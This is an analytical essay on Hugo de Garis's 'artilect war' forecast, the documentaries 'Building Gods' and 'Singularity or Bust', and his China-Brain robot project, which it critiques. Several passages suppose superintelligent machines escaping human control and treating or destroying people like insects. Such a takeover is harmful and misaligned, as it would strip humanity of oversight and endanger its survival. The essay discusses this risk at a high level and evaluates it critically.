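# Hugo de Garis in the documentaries "Building Gods" and "Singularity or Bust"

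## De Garis's artilect war argument and the two films

Hugo de Garis, born in Sydney in 1947, is a retired artificial intelligence researcher who spent about twenty years trying to build what he called artificial brains, while warning that work like his would lead to a war with billions of dead. He studied applied mathematics and theoretical physics, tutored mathematics in Cambridge, worked for computer firms in Brussels, and at forty went back to university there for a doctorate. He studied how to evolve neural networks, or webs of simulated brain cells. A program generated networks at random, measured how far each could make a pair of stick legs walk, and bred the next generation from the best walkers. In 1992 he took the method to Japan to try to build a brain of a billion artificial neurons. He moved to Starlab, a laboratory in Brussels, in 2000 and to Utah State University in 2001. From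 2006 he worked in China, at the universities of Wuhan and Xiamen, where he ran the China-Brain Project, a robot-brain programme, before retiring in 2010.

Two small documentaries feature de Garis in the later part of his career. Ken Gumbs's *Building Gods* (2006) consists of interviews about machines more intelligent than people. According to the CosmoLearning website, the speakers include a theologian, a philosopher, a brain builder and a cyborg. Raj Dye's *Singularity or Bust* (2012), shot in China in 2009, is about de Garis and Ben Goertzel, an American AI researcher who was working with him. The title refers to the singularity, the point at which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and change becomes hard to foresee. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) posted the film's passage on the war separately as *The Artilect War* (2014). According to the IEET's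 summary, de Garis describes a future conflict between supporters and opponents of machines more intelligent than people.

De Garis made the argument before either film. In *What If AI Succeeds?* (1989), he expected the politics of the next century to center on which species should dominate the planet, and he called for a world conference on the question. He calls the rival species the artilect, short for "artificial intellect", meaning a machine vastly more intelligent than any human. He developed the argument at length in a draft of his book, *The Artilect War* (2001), which ETC Publications published in 2005. He also published a short version as an essay, *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* (2001), and restated the argument in a paper for a 2008 AI conference, also titled *The Artilect War*.

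De Garis argues that physics permits computers with far more capacity than the brain, and that neuroscience will eventually show engineers how to make them intelligent. Nobody will be able to guarantee that machines so superior to humans will spare them, so he expects people to divide over whether to build them. One side will see a threat to the survival of the species and the other a chance to create something close to a god, which he considers enough to cause a war. He predicts that such a war, fought with late twenty-first-century weapons, would kill billions.

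### The capacity of a grain of matter

De Garis likes to say that a grain of sugar has trillions of times more potential computing capacity than a human brain. He bases this claim on two calculations. For the brain, he multiplies 10¹¹ neurons by about 10⁴ connections each to get 10¹⁵ connections (synapses), and assumes each can signal at up to 10 bits a second. For matter, he takes an object of a few cubic centimetres, containing nearly 10²⁴ atoms, and assumes that each atom stores one bit and can switch between 0 and 1 in a femtosecond, a millionth of a billionth of a second.

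Brain: 10¹⁵ synapses × 10 bits per second = 10¹⁶ bits per second

Matter: 10²⁴ atoms × 10¹⁵ switches per second = 10³⁹ bits per second

The object is faster than the brain by a factor of 10²³. In the book draft de Garis shrinks it to a cubic millimetre, small enough to inject into someone's head. This reduces the advantage about a thousandfold, to about 10²⁰, so his own figures would support a much larger claim than "trillions". His figures for larger machines are inconsistent. An asteroid-sized one runs at 10⁵⁵ bits a second in the essay and at 10⁵² in the 2008 paper. His figure for the brain is also inexact, since newer counts of its synapses would lower it several times over. None of this weakens his argument much, because the estimated advantage is so large.

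The assumptions about matter are easier to challenge. De Garis arrived at one bit per atom by extending Moore's law to about 2020. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every year or two. That date has passed, and commercial memory still uses a great many atoms to store each bit. He was therefore wrong about the timetable, though not necessarily about the limit.

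Heat is a harder problem, because erasing a bit of information releases a minimum amount of it, roughly 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature, as the physicist Rolf Landauer showed in the 1960s. If each of those 10³⁹ switching operations per second erased a bit, an object the size of an apple would give off about 3 × 10¹⁸ watts, more than fifteen times the sunlight that reaches the whole Earth. De Garis writes that such circuits would explode. His remedy is reversible computing, in which every circuit element has as many outputs as inputs, so that no information is lost. The machine computes an answer, copies it, and then runs backwards to its starting state. In principle it need give off almost no heat, but reversible circuits approach that ideal by running slowly, and the estimate assumes that every atom switches a quadrillion times a second. The 10³⁹ figure is therefore better read as an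 upper limit under ideal conditions than as a description of a machine anyone knows how to design.

However, even if the result were ten billion times smaller, a hand-sized object would still far exceed the brain in raw operations, so the premise is fairly robust as a claim about hardware.

### From capacity to intelligence

A count of bit flips does not measure what the flips accomplish. De Garis concedes in the essay that massive speed and size "do not automatically equate to massive intelligence" and calls them prerequisites. In the 2008 paper he notes that the top supercomputers of the day were already close to his 10¹⁶ bits a second but nowhere near human intelligence.

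De Garis expects neuroscience to fill the gap. He thinks nanotechnology, engineering at the scale of molecules, will produce robots small enough to explore a living brain and record how its circuits work. Brain builders would copy each discovery into their machines as it came. He thinks enough knowledge would eventually accumulate for an "intelligence theory", an account of why one brain is cleverer than another, and engineers could then increase the relevant quantities at will. Critics such as the physicist Roger Penrose doubt that computation alone can yield a conscious mind. De Garis replies that nature already assembles intelligent, conscious beings out of molecules, and that science could copy the way an embryo grows if it had to.

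That reply is good but limited. Human brains prove that matter can be arranged to think at the human level, but not at a level trillions of trillions of times higher. De Garis has no unit for measuring such a level, and he moves from a ratio of bits per second to a ratio of intelligence without explaining why the two would be proportional. The war argument doesn't depend on the larger claim, however. It requires only machines clever enough to overpower humanity if they turned against it, and a modest lead over human beings might be enough for that.

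### Why nobody could promise safety

De Garis allows that artilects, if they are built, might feel grateful to their makers, or might lose interest and leave the planet. But he argues that no one could be sure. People swat mosquitoes without thinking about the billions of cells in each one, and an artilect might regard people the same way.

De Garis supports the analogy with an argument from his own laboratory work. He believed that a brain with a quadrillion connections would be too complex to design by hand, so builders would have to use evolutionary engineering, which relies on random variation and selection. Engineers can use this method without understanding the product, because selection depends only on how well a network performs. In the draft, de Garis calls this the method's great strength but also the best argument for opponents of artilects, since nobody could predict a machine's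 behavior from circuits that nobody understands. Factory tests would not settle the matter, because a machine with human intelligence or more might be dangerous during the test. He dismisses as naive the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's idea of building obedience into robots.

The argument depends on the assumption that evolution is the only way to build such a machine, or at least that every other way leaves it equally opaque. De Garis asserts this more than he shows it. But the opponents of artilects in his forecast demand zero risk, and they conclude that the only way to achieve it is never to build the machines. Almost no engineering evidence could satisfy people who reason this way, which is why he forecasts that they will be impossible to bargain with.

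### Cosmists, Terrans and Cyborgists

De Garis uses the name Cosmists, from "cosmos", for people who want artilects built even at the risk of human extinction. Their motives are partly religious. He describes Cosmism as a scientist's religion in which humanity is a stepping stone to a higher form of being, and its most fanatical followers consider one artilect worth a trillion trillion people. Terrans, from the Latin for earth, oppose building artilects because the machines could destroy humanity. Cyborgists want to become artilects themselves by adding machinery to their own brains. De Garis calls them "Cyborgs" in the 2008 paper and uses "cyborgist" in the article *The Coming Artilect War* (2012). He rejects their hope that merging with machines would prevent the conflict, and expects Terrans to treat them as Cosmists in disguise. He is a Cosmist by conviction, but he also warns of the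 danger that Terrans fear.

De Garis's evidence that people will split comes from his lectures, which he ended by asking the audience to vote on whether humanity should build artilects despite the danger. He had expected about one in ten to say yes, but usually between 40 and 60 per cent did. These votes are weak evidence about humanity as a whole, because the voters had chosen to attend a talk on the subject, had just heard the case from a man who found artilects magnificent, and risked nothing by raising a hand. In the draft, de Garis himself predicts that most people will join the Terran side out of fear once the machines come close to human intelligence, and that probably every country will end up with an official Terran policy.

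In de Garis's argument, commercial and military interests keep the Cosmists in the contest. He expects household robots, teaching machines and similar products to become the basis of the world economy, so a ban would ruin powerful companies. He also expects China and the United States to compete over intelligent weapons, with neither defence ministry willing to fall behind.

### How the dispute becomes a war

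He gives two accounts of how the war starts. In the draft, a series of incidents turns the public against the machines, perhaps a household robot poisoning its owners or military robots running out of control. Governments ban further development. Committed Cosmists go into hiding and then into space, where a few hundred of them build artilects and advanced weapons on an asteroid, using a mining company as a front. The Terrans find out, each side threatens to annihilate the other, and deterrence fails. In the 2008 paper, events stay on Earth. Political parties form around the question, and assassins kill the heads of brain-building companies. The Terrans seize a world government in order to exterminate the Cosmists and Cyborgists before artilects make resistance hopeless, but the Cosmists have anticipated this and are armed.

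De Garis labels the asteroid story speculation and says its details matter little to him because he thinks most scenarios end the same way. He also lists eight ways catastrophe might not happen and rejects each one. For example, he grants that artilects might rise gradually and then leave peacefully, but answers that responsible Terran leaders would never take that risk. In the draft, he expects the Cosmists to prevail eventually, perhaps after several wars. *Why “The Artilect War”*, a reader's review on Valerie Cullers's website, reports the same outcome in the printed book.

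De Garis places the war in the second half of this century, usually late in it. In the draft, he also predicts a debate among intellectuals between 2000 and 2010, a brain-building industry worth over a trillion dollars a year by 2020, mature nanotechnology by 2020 to 2030, and the first "interestingly" intelligent artilects no earlier than 2030.

In the draft's glossary, de Garis makes his forecast of a war between human camps depend on slow progress, a condition that the shorter texts leave out. He defines "climbing time" as the years between the first signs of intelligence in artilects and the moment when their intelligence rises sharply. If it lasts less than about five years, he writes, the debate will not have time to heat up and there will be no artilect war, though humanity might still face a war with the machines themselves, which it would certainly lose. He bets on ten years or more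 because he expects researchers to decipher the brain piece by piece.

*Hugo de Garis*, an early profile on Goertzel's website, raises the simpler doubt that another world war, if one came, would more likely be fought over religion, money and national pride than over artilects. De Garis's favourite precedent also gives reason for doubt. He compares the artilect question with the question of who should own capital, which divided the twentieth-century world into capitalist and communist blocs. That conflict killed a great many people, yet the two nuclear powers leading the blocs never went to war with each other directly, although each saw its survival at stake. The high stakes gave them a reason to hold back as well as a reason to strike first.

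### The gigadeath figure

"Gigadeath" is de Garis's word for deaths in the billions. He gets this figure by extending a graph of deaths in major wars. The graph in the 2008 paper shows 1 million deaths for the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million for the First World War, and 50 to 100 million for the Second, then projects "billions" for the artilect war.

Almost any curve can be fitted to three points. If deaths grow by a constant percentage each year, a curve fitted to de Garis's figures (with 75 million for the Second World War) reaches about six billion by 2090, but if they grow by a constant amount, the same points give roughly 120 million. The exponential forecast also depends heavily on the first figure. Many historians put the Napoleonic toll at several million, and starting from five million instead of one cuts the forecast below gigadeath, to around 700 million.

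The graph's smooth rise also depends on which wars are included. Adding the Taiping Rebellion in China would break it, because that war killed perhaps 20 to 30 million people in the mid-nineteenth century, about as many as the First World War. The graph omits the decades since 1945, which have seen no war on the scale of the Second World War, and de Garis does not adjust for world population growth. In the essay he starts instead from 200 million political deaths in the whole twentieth century, including purges and genocides, and still arrives at billions of deaths.

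De Garis could have reached his figure of billions of deaths without a graph, by considering what the weapons can do. A war fought with large nuclear arsenals, or with the engineered plagues he imagines, could kill that many people regardless of the death toll of the Napoleonic Wars. That argument would establish how large an artilect war could be, but not whether one is likely.

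## What the interviews in "Building Gods" show

Ken Gumbs, who taught video at a Chicago high school, filmed de Garis in Utah before de Garis moved to China. In Reel Chicago's *Feature doc “It’s Called the Future”*, Gumbs explained that he came to the subject while transcribing footage for another documentary. He wondered whether software could do the job for him, and then when computers would be able to do all human work. The de Garis interview probably took place in 2003 or 2004, since the undated article reports that Gumbs had filmed it "last summer" and hoped to finish the documentary by mid-2005. He was paying for the production himself and needed an estimated $25,000 to complete it.

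Gumbs believed that artificial intelligence would matter as much in the coming century as nuclear technology had in the last. He asked what the world would be like if people had debated the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, before the research on chain reactions. In his film, he wanted to ask whether anyone should build such machines and, if not, whether anyone could stop it.

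### The speakers, the title and the audience

The Toronto Transhumanist Association helped to present Gumbs's film in October 2006. Transhumanists favour using technology to extend human abilities. George Dvorsky was the association's co-founder and president, according to IEET's *Journalism, Human Enhancement & The Singularity* (2013). A post on his blog, *TTA screening of "Building Gods"* (2006), names four of the speakers, who match the four roles in CosmoLearning's description of the film. De Garis is the brain builder, Nick Bostrom of the World Transhumanist Association is the philosopher, and Kevin Warwick is the cyborg. Warwick, a British cyberneticist, had put a chip in his arm to read signals from his nerves and use them to control a robotic arm.

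The theologian in the film is Anne Foerst. *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (Geraci and Robinson, 2019) credits her as the first theologian to argue systematically that relationships with intelligent machines could have religious benefits. Gumbs had also hoped to film the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose optimism would have balanced de Garis's apocalyptic view. The screening post does not list Kurzweil among the speakers, but two of those who did speak, Bostrom and Warwick, were not opposed to the technology.

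The film's working title was *It's Called the Future*. The final title repeats the first two words of de Garis's essay *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?*, which appeared on Kurzweil's website in 2001. Gumbs may have borrowed them, but there is no direct evidence that he did. The essay's title also raises the possibility of extermination, which the film's title leaves out.

The Toronto screening used an 80-minute rough cut, and a rough cut also circulated on Google Video. Between 20 and 25 people came, most of them from local secular and humanist groups. They then discussed friendly AI, consciousness, uploading (copying a mind into a computer), and how people without enhancements might hope to be treated by a far superior intellect. A war between human camps is not among the topics listed in the post. Many in the audience were new to transhumanism, and most had never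 heard of de Garis, Kurzweil, Bostrom or Warwick. In 2001 de Garis had predicted that the artilect debate would be on everyone's mind "within a few years". Dvorsky (2004), in *Transhumanism Evolves in Silence*, had already described how hard it was to get people to notice the movement.

### An unsigned review

The most detailed account of what de Garis says on screen is a short review by an unnamed writer. According to the reviewer, de Garis admits that humans and machines may evolve and merge together, which would avoid the split he predicts. He calls the people who would take this middle way "cyborgians". The reviewer says de Garis "seemed embarrassed to have to say it" because it would ruin his "alarmist" vision of the future.

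Copies of the review appear on CosmoLearning and in *AI and Robotics*, a collection of links on Pearltrees. In the CosmoLearning copy, the reviewer praises Gumbs for skipping the usual predictions of dates and going straight to questions such as what intelligence is and what a soul is. The Pearltrees copy includes a remark that the film skirted around the singularity. Both copies refer to "this kind of sociological split" without mentioning a split earlier, so they probably derive from a longer original. The reviewer was evidently familiar with transhumanism and took care to note that the film was not explicitly against it. Dvorsky could plausibly have written the review, since he moderated the discussion in Toronto, but this is only a guess, and the passage does not appear in his post about the screening.

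The review is reasonable evidence that de Garis mentioned the middle way. It is much weaker evidence that he was embarrassed, which the reviewer inferred from his manner, and even weaker evidence of the motive. De Garis's later writing doesn't suggest that he wanted to hide the idea. His 2001 essay has only Cosmists and Terrans, but he lists the Cyborgs as a third major camp in the abstract of his 2008 conference paper.

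"Alarmist" is a judgment on the forecast, and other readers in 2006 had a similar first impression. Christianity Today's *Human Nature on Trial* (2006) likened the book version of *The Artilect War* to the premise of a summer science-fiction blockbuster, but added that de Garis "isn't just musing".

Even a full transcript would answer only some of these questions. An interview can establish what a person was willing to say on camera by a certain date, but not whether his forecast is sound or whether other researchers share it. The audience also hears only the answers an editor chose. Gumbs picked speakers with strong and unusual positions, so the interviews don't show what AI researchers in general believed.

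### If people merge with the machines

The middle way is a serious objection to de Garis's forecast. The war he predicts requires people to choose between humanity and its successor. If they add machinery to their brains a little at a time, they may never face that choice, because there will be no clear point at which the human ends and the machine begins. Warwick's implant is an early and modest example. Warwick's writing also moved in this direction, from a 1997 book on why robots would rule the world to work on the ethics of cyborgs by 2003.

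De Garis replies that if a person put his cubic millimetre of engineered matter in her head, her original brain would supply only about one part in 10²⁰ of her total capacity. He concludes that she would be an artilect in all but name, and that Terrans would have as much reason to fear her as any other artilect. The profile of him in *Hugo de Garis on AI* (Danaylov, 2012), a page introducing a 90-minute interview, adds the political claim that a sizable share of humanity will refuse to become cyborgs and will not accept the risk that advanced cyborgs might wipe them out.

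This reply refutes the idea that merging would remove the division altogether, because people who had changed themselves would still be divided from people who hadn't. But the objection is about gradual change, and in his example a single injection turns an ordinary human into an artilect.

A factor of 10²⁰ is about 66 doublings. If implant capacity doubled every year, roughly the pace the 2001 essay gives for computer chips, the whole change would take about 66 years. Most people who upgraded regularly would be only a few doublings ahead of or behind their neighbours at any time. Terrans would have to decide early which doubling made someone an enemy, while the people just past it were still recognisable as relatives and colleagues.

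Gradual change creates another difficulty for de Garis. The war he predicts depends on slow progress in machine intelligence, but slow progress would also make a peaceful alternative more likely, because people would have time to merge with the machines.

De Garis could answer that this only delays the conflict. Someone who refused every implant would eventually live among beings he could not understand or resist, however slowly they had developed. This is true, but it does not easily lead to billions of deaths. If nearly everyone had upgraded, the people who refused would be a weak minority. If almost nobody had, the majority could restrict implants by law. For a war on the scale he predicts, both camps would have to be powerful at the same time. To strike first, the Terrans would also have to agree on when to do it.

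Apart from de Garis's reply, the merging objection has another weakness, which is that it assumes enhanced people could keep up with machines that have no human part. Events since the film favour de Garis over the reviewer on this point, because developers have so far put most of their effort into the machines. The strongest AI systems of 2026 run in data centres, while brain implants are mainly experimental medical devices used by small numbers of patients. If separate machines become vastly more intelligent than people first, nobody will have had the chance to merge with them gradually, and the question of whether to build them will remain much as de Garis put it.

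### The builder who warns

De Garis was already known as both a builder and a prophet of doom when Gumbs filmed him. In 1997, while he was working in Japan, *Wired* published an article by Kristi Coale headlined "The Architect of Man's Demise."

In the 2001 essay, the frankest statement of his position, de Garis asks whether he is a Cosmist or a Terran and answers, "I'm both." He says that human extinction would be a smaller tragedy than artilects never being born, and admits that this "sounds monstrous". He would love to be remembered as the father of the artificial brain, but not as the "father of gigadeaths". He says a true Cosmist would keep quiet and get on with the work, but he speaks out because he thinks humanity should have the chance to stop artilects from arising.

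A person can value and fear the same thing without contradiction, but de Garis's practical advice is harder to defend. He argues in the essay that work on artificial brains should not stop, because for about thirty years they will be too useful to suppress. But he also expects yearly spending on brain-based computers to reach hundreds of trillions of dollars, so by his own reasoning each useful product would make a ban harder. To have a real choice, humanity should decide before the industry grows, but he advises letting it grow first.

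He is also inconsistent about whether humanity has a choice. He wants to give people the chance to stop the artilects, yet says their rise is "probably" inevitable and sees "no way out" of the war. If he is right about the war, his warning can't achieve its purpose. The most charitable interpretation is that he thinks a ban is very unlikely but that people have a right to try for one.

Gumbs's comparison with the atomic bomb has a useful precedent in the physicist Leo Szilard, who helped to start the American bomb programme and in 1945 organised a petition to restrain the bomb's use against Japan. Szilard had wanted the bomb because he feared that Germany would build one first, but de Garis faced no comparable emergency. He wanted to build artificial brains partly because he thought their distant descendants would be worth more than humanity, which makes his position harder to excuse than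 Szilard's.

His share of the danger was small, however. The machine he was planning in Brussels in 2001 would have had nearly 100 million artificial neurons, about a thousandth as many as a human brain has, and he did not claim that it would be dangerous. Any responsibility he had came from encouraging a field of research. He described himself in the essay as the planet's pioneering brain builder, and a warning of billions of deaths made that role sound more important. This is a reason to be cautious about his account of himself, but probably not to doubt his sincerity, since he kept giving the warning after he retired and had no laboratory to promote.

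At the time of the 2012 interview, de Garis was 64 and had returned to studying pure mathematics and mathematical physics. He recorded graduate-level lectures at home and posted them on YouTube. His war forecast is essentially unchanged on Danaylov's page. According to the page, de Garis was also advising on a Hollywood film about artilects, planned for 2013. He expected this film and Steven Spielberg's *Robopocalypse* to make the subject mainstream by 2014. Spielberg put *Robopocalypse* on hold in 2013.

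A more recent conversation with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who argues that advanced AI may be impossible to control, shows that de Garis's position has changed little. According to the summary in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Are We the Bootloader for Superintelligence?*, he "remains torn" between the grandeur of superhuman intelligence and the danger to humanity. Current AI systems impress him, and he treats them almost as intellectual companions, but he still doubts that anyone can guarantee lasting control over machines that improve themselves. The 2001 essay expresses the same two attitudes, so the reviewer's description of him as an alarmist leaves out his attraction to superhuman intelligence.

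### Artilects as an apocalypse

Robert Geraci, a professor of religious studies, reads *The Artilect War* as a religious apocalypse. He uses the name "Apocalyptic AI" for a movement whose main authors are Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec. Geraci and Robinson list de Garis's book among the movement's side contributions and trace its structure to Jewish and Christian texts such as the Book of Revelation. The movement's followers divide the world into mind and body, or software and hardware. They feel alienated by slow learning and mortal bodies, and they expect a glorious future in which machine minds fill the universe and people join them by uploading themselves.

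Much of this fits de Garis. In the essay, he complains about the "puny human level" and "pathetic little lives of 80 years". He expects artilects to be practically immortal, and he himself calls Cosmism a religion.

The ending of de Garis's forecast fits less well with the scheme that Geraci and Robinson describe, in which believers can look forward to escaping death by moving into machines. His forecast includes the final battle of an apocalypse, but only the Cyborgists can hope to escape death this way.

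A forecast can have a religious structure and still be true. Nuclear weapons were dangerous even though people had been expecting the end of the world for thousands of years. But Geraci's reading is a reason to look closely at the parts of the story that a religious plot would require regardless of the evidence, most obviously the two irreconcilable camps and the final war. De Garis's evidence is also thinnest on these two points. Beth Singler, another contributor to the symposium, argues that anxiety lies behind both the hope and the fear in apocalyptic visions of AI. That would explain why one man could feel both, though it wouldn't show that either was mistaken.

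### The politics of a ban in 2026

Part of the political dispute that de Garis expected has begun. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause the development of advanced systems, according to a November 2026 article in *Reason* magazine. It has not become law. The proposed ban is close to what de Garis expected Terrans to want, and in the draft of his book, the Cosmists go into hiding after a government ban.

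The rest of the sequence he predicted has not happened. Cosmists and Terrans have not formed armed camps, and the bill's sponsors are using ordinary legislation. De Garis dates the war to the second half of the century, so its absence in 2026 is no evidence against his prediction. The bill is only weak evidence for it, because many people who expected no war also expected governments to argue about dangerous machines.

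In 2001 de Garis thought artificial brains would be too useful to suppress until about 2031. The timing of the proposed ban is more informative, because members of Congress introduced it about five years before that date. The bill has not passed so far, and he might reply that this confirms his view, but most bills in Congress never become law, including those that threaten nobody's profits.

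## What the China-Brain Project's own papers report

De Garis's last attempt to build an artificial brain was the China-Brain Project at Xiamen University, which was supposed to run from 2008 to 2011. *The China-Brain Project*, a paper by de Garis, Zhou and colleagues, described it in October 2008, when it was about six months old and employed some twenty people. The paper defines an artificial brain as a network of neural networks. Each small network, or module, performs one simple task, and tens of thousands of them together control a robot. The paper compares this to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's "society of mind", in which many unintelligent agents combine into an intelligent whole.

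### Evolved parts and a hand-made plan

The design has four steps. First, an engineer chooses a task, such as recognising a particular face, and decides how to score a network's attempts at it. A program then evolves a network for the task, called a module, on circuit boards whose chips users can rewire with software. Second, the finished module is loaded into the memory of a PC or a cluster of PCs. Third, people the team calls "brain architects" decide how to connect the modules, for example by sending the output of module 2849 to the second input of module 9361. Finally, a program works through all the modules in turn, calculating each one's output from the signals it receives. It has to update every neuron 25 times a second, which is the team's definition of real time. The results determine what the robot does. The robot was a NAO, a 58-centimetre humanoid with 25 motors, made by the French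 company Aldebaran and priced at about $20,000.

Evolution therefore produces the individual modules, but people design the brain that combines them. De Garis had argued that a full-sized brain would be too complex to design by hand, yet his team in Xiamen planned to specify every connection between modules.

Human labour was also likely to be a tighter limit than computing speed. The team hoped to evolve a module in about a second, so 50,000 modules would take 14 hours. But de Garis and Korkin (2001) had estimated in *An artificial brain* that an engineer needs half an hour to think up one module's function and scoring rule. For 50,000 modules that comes to 25,000 hours, or more than twelve years of full-time work for one person. Twenty people could have done this work, but the estimate leaves out the time needed to collect training images, connect the modules and find out why they don't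 work together.

### The Parcone network

The team called its module design Parcone, short for "partially connected neural evolutionary" model. De Garis's earlier networks had been fully connected, which means that every neuron sent signals to every other. This is practical for a small network, but the Xiamen team wanted modules to take in camera images, with one input neuron for each pixel value. An image of 60 by 60 pixels has three colour values per pixel:

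60 × 60 × 3 = 10,800 input neurons

10,800 × 10,800 = 116,640,000 connections

Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly a signal counts. Evolving a network means finding good values for these weights by storing and testing a population of candidate networks. With 100 candidates, roughly the number de Garis used on his previous machine, evolving a single face detector from fully connected networks would require nearly twelve billion weights.

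In a Parcone network, each neuron has a list of only its own connections. If each of the 10,800 neurons had 100 connections, the lists would hold about a million entries, less than 1 per cent of the number needed for full connection. Each list is a hash table, a data structure in which the program calculates an entry's position from its identification number instead of searching for it. Each entry records the neuron at the other end of the connection and the connection's weight. Mutation changes the weights and adds and cuts connections at random, so evolution searches for a good wiring pattern as well as good weights.

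This solves the storage problem, but it doesn't make recognition easy. When a face moves a few pixels to the left, it activates a different set of input neurons. The team describes no mechanism that would treat the two images as the same face, so a module would have to learn this from its training examples.

### Faces and shoes

The first test used photographs of six people, with five pictures of each from different angles. To make a detector for one person, the team trained a module on three pictures of that person as positive examples and three pictures each of two other people as negative ones. The module gave a strong positive signal for the pictures of that person left out of training, and the authors concluded that it "generalized well".

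Each person had only five pictures, so that conclusion rests on two new photographs for each detector. The authors report no results for unseen pictures of other people. A module that responded to almost any face except the two it had learned to reject would have passed the test as they describe it. Pictures of one person can also share clothes or lighting, and an evolved module can use any difference that separates the training examples.

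The team also evolved detectors for shoes and mobile phones. Shoe detectors rejected about 95 per cent of faces, and face detectors rejected about the same share of shoes. The paper does not give the number of images behind this percentage. Shoes and faces look very different, so the result is weak evidence that a detector could distinguish a shoe from a slipper.

Even if the figure held for every pair of objects, it would be too low for the planned brain. If each of 1,000 detectors wrongly accepted 5 per cent of the objects it should reject, the robot would make about fifty false recognitions whenever it looked at something. The team also wanted the robot to treat an object as new if every detector gave a negative signal, and to evolve a detector for it on the spot. But with 100 detectors making independent errors at this rate, all of them would correctly reject a new object only about 0.6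 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁰⁰). Similar detectors would probably make some of the same mistakes, which would improve the odds, and brain architects could combine several detectors to reduce errors, but the published tests do not show that either would be enough.

Chen, Gao and de Garis (2010), in *CuParcone*, later moved the evolution onto graphics processors and tested it on telling men's faces from women's. The new version ran 323 times faster than the old one did on an ordinary single-processor server. It was no less accurate, and its accuracy was comparable to the published results of other methods. This is the project's strongest technical result, but it concerns networks working alone.

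### Tens of thousands of dummy modules

The claim that an ordinary PC could run tens of thousands of modules in real time comes from a test of calculation speed. The team gave imaginary modules about 1,000 connections each, with dummy weights, and measured how many modules the computer could update 25 times a second. Dummy weights were reasonable for measuring the load, because a multiplication takes about as long with a meaningless weight as with a useful one. The test provides no evidence that the modules would do anything sensible together.

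The assumption of 1,000 connections is also optimistic for vision. A module with 10,800 inputs and 1,000 connections could use less than a tenth of its image. If it used every input once, it would need about eleven times as many connections, and the PC could run only a few thousand such modules. The laboratory's cluster of ten to twenty PCs might have made up the difference, so computing power was probably not the main obstacle. Errors passing from one module to the next were a bigger uncertainty. The authors expected every large increase in the number of modules to create new problems.

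### What the robot could demonstrate

The team planned to produce the robot's movements with Choregraphe, commercial software that Aldebaran supplied with the NAO. It had originally intended to evolve modules for the motors but dropped the idea after seeing what Choregraphe could do, according to *The China Brain Project* by de Garis, Chen and Goertzel (2011). They call the project a "hybrid" of evolved modules, Choregraphe routines and ordinary code. The team expected to use standard products to convert speech to text and text to speech, while its own language research concentrated on understanding commands such as "Go to the door." The dean of the school wanted the robot to have some self-awareness and called the work the "Conscious Robot Project", but in October 2008 the team was still considering what the self-awareness work would involve.

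Besides the detectors, the team planned to evolve decision modules, which would choose among hundreds of movements based on what the robot sensed and on internal states such as boredom or "hunger" (a low battery).

The team's measure of success could not have shown whether the evolved modules improved the robot's behavior. The team wanted a casual observer to feel that the robot "has a brain behind it", the same test that de Garis and Korkin had set for an earlier robot. A few hand-written rules choosing among smooth, commercially made movements might have created the same impression. A better test would have been to replace the evolved modules with simple rules and see whether the robot performed worse. The team openly stated that one purpose of the display was to impress observers enough to keep the project's funding.

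### The brain promised for 2001

The Chinese plan was a new version of one that de Garis had pursued since 1993, when he started the CAM-Brain Project at ATR, a telecommunications research institute near Kyoto. In *CAM-Brain* (1996), de Garis traces the idea to a simulated four-legged creature named Lizzy. Separate modules let Lizzy walk, turn, peck at food and detect other animals, but each new module slowed the simulation. Running more than about a dozen on his Macintosh was impractical, so he looked for faster hardware.

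De Garis grew neural networks inside a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change state according to the states of their neighbours. Instructions moved along trails of cells and made them lengthen, turn or branch, and trails that collided could form synapses. He evolved the sequence of instructions. The two-dimensional version needed more than 11,000 hand-written rules and produced a simple artificial retina that could measure the speed and direction of a moving line. The three-dimensional version needed over 60,000 rules, too many to build directly into electronics, so de Garis and Korkin switched to a much simpler model with one-bit signals. Korkin's company, Genobyte, built a machine to run it, using 72 programmable chips. A user had to specify exactly which outputs a module should give for which inputs. *Hugo de Garis*, the profile on Goertzel's website, calls this the machine's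 main limitation, since many kinds of learning are hard to describe that way.

In *ATR's Billion Neuron Artificial Brain Project* (1997), de Garis still expected to deliver the billion neurons by 2001, as planned. By April 2000, the figure in de Garis, Korkin and Shimohara's *ATR's "CAM-Brain Machine" (CBM) and Artificial Brains* (2000) was 40 million. In early 2001 the brain had still not been built, and the plan was for 75 million neurons, less than a tenth of the original target, to control a robot kitten.

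Broderick (2002), in *the exciting and dismal life of Hugo de Garis*, reposted de Garis's account of how the project ended. Starlab bought one of the machines for half a million dollars, but its first building had poor cooling, and the power often failed when someone switched the machine on. The machine worked in a larger building, but the hardware designer turned it off over the internet because Starlab had not paid the full price. Starlab went bankrupt in 2001. De Garis had seen the machine run for only "about a month". His account is one side of a bitter dispute, but it explains why a machine that could evolve single modules in seconds never produced the promised brain.

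In the same account, de Garis predicted that quantum computing would largely replace evolutionary methods. Two years later he was again planning to use evolved modules. *MULTI-MOD* (de Garis and Batty, 2004) presented PC software for controlling a brain made of 10,000 such modules.

### Money, targets and outcome

De Garis first described the Chinese project as a four-year grant of 3 million RMB, about $430,000 at the time. In *The "China-brain" project* (2008), he emphasises how cheap the method is, listing $3,000 of equipment: a $1,500 circuit board, a $1,000 robot and a $500 PC. By October 2008 the budget was 10.5 million RMB, and the robot alone cost more than six times the earlier equipment total. It is unclear from the October report whether the larger sum included the first grant. Wood (2009), in *The China Brain project and the future of industry*, quotes a conference-goer's post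 that de Garis had "already received" all 10.5 million, which is weak evidence that he had the money. The 2011 chapter gives a budget of "some 10 million RMB".

The budget more than tripled during 2008, but the lower end of the new target was below the old one:

| Plan | Intended size | Due |
|---|---|---|
| CAM-Brain, 1996 | 1 billion neurons | 2001 |
| Robot kitten, 1997 | 10,000 modules | 1998 |
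| Robot kitten, 2001 | 75 million neurons in 64,000 modules | about 2003 |
| China-Brain, first version, 2008 | about 15,000 modules | end of 2011 |
| China-Brain, October 2008 | 10,000 to 50,000 modules | end of 2011 |

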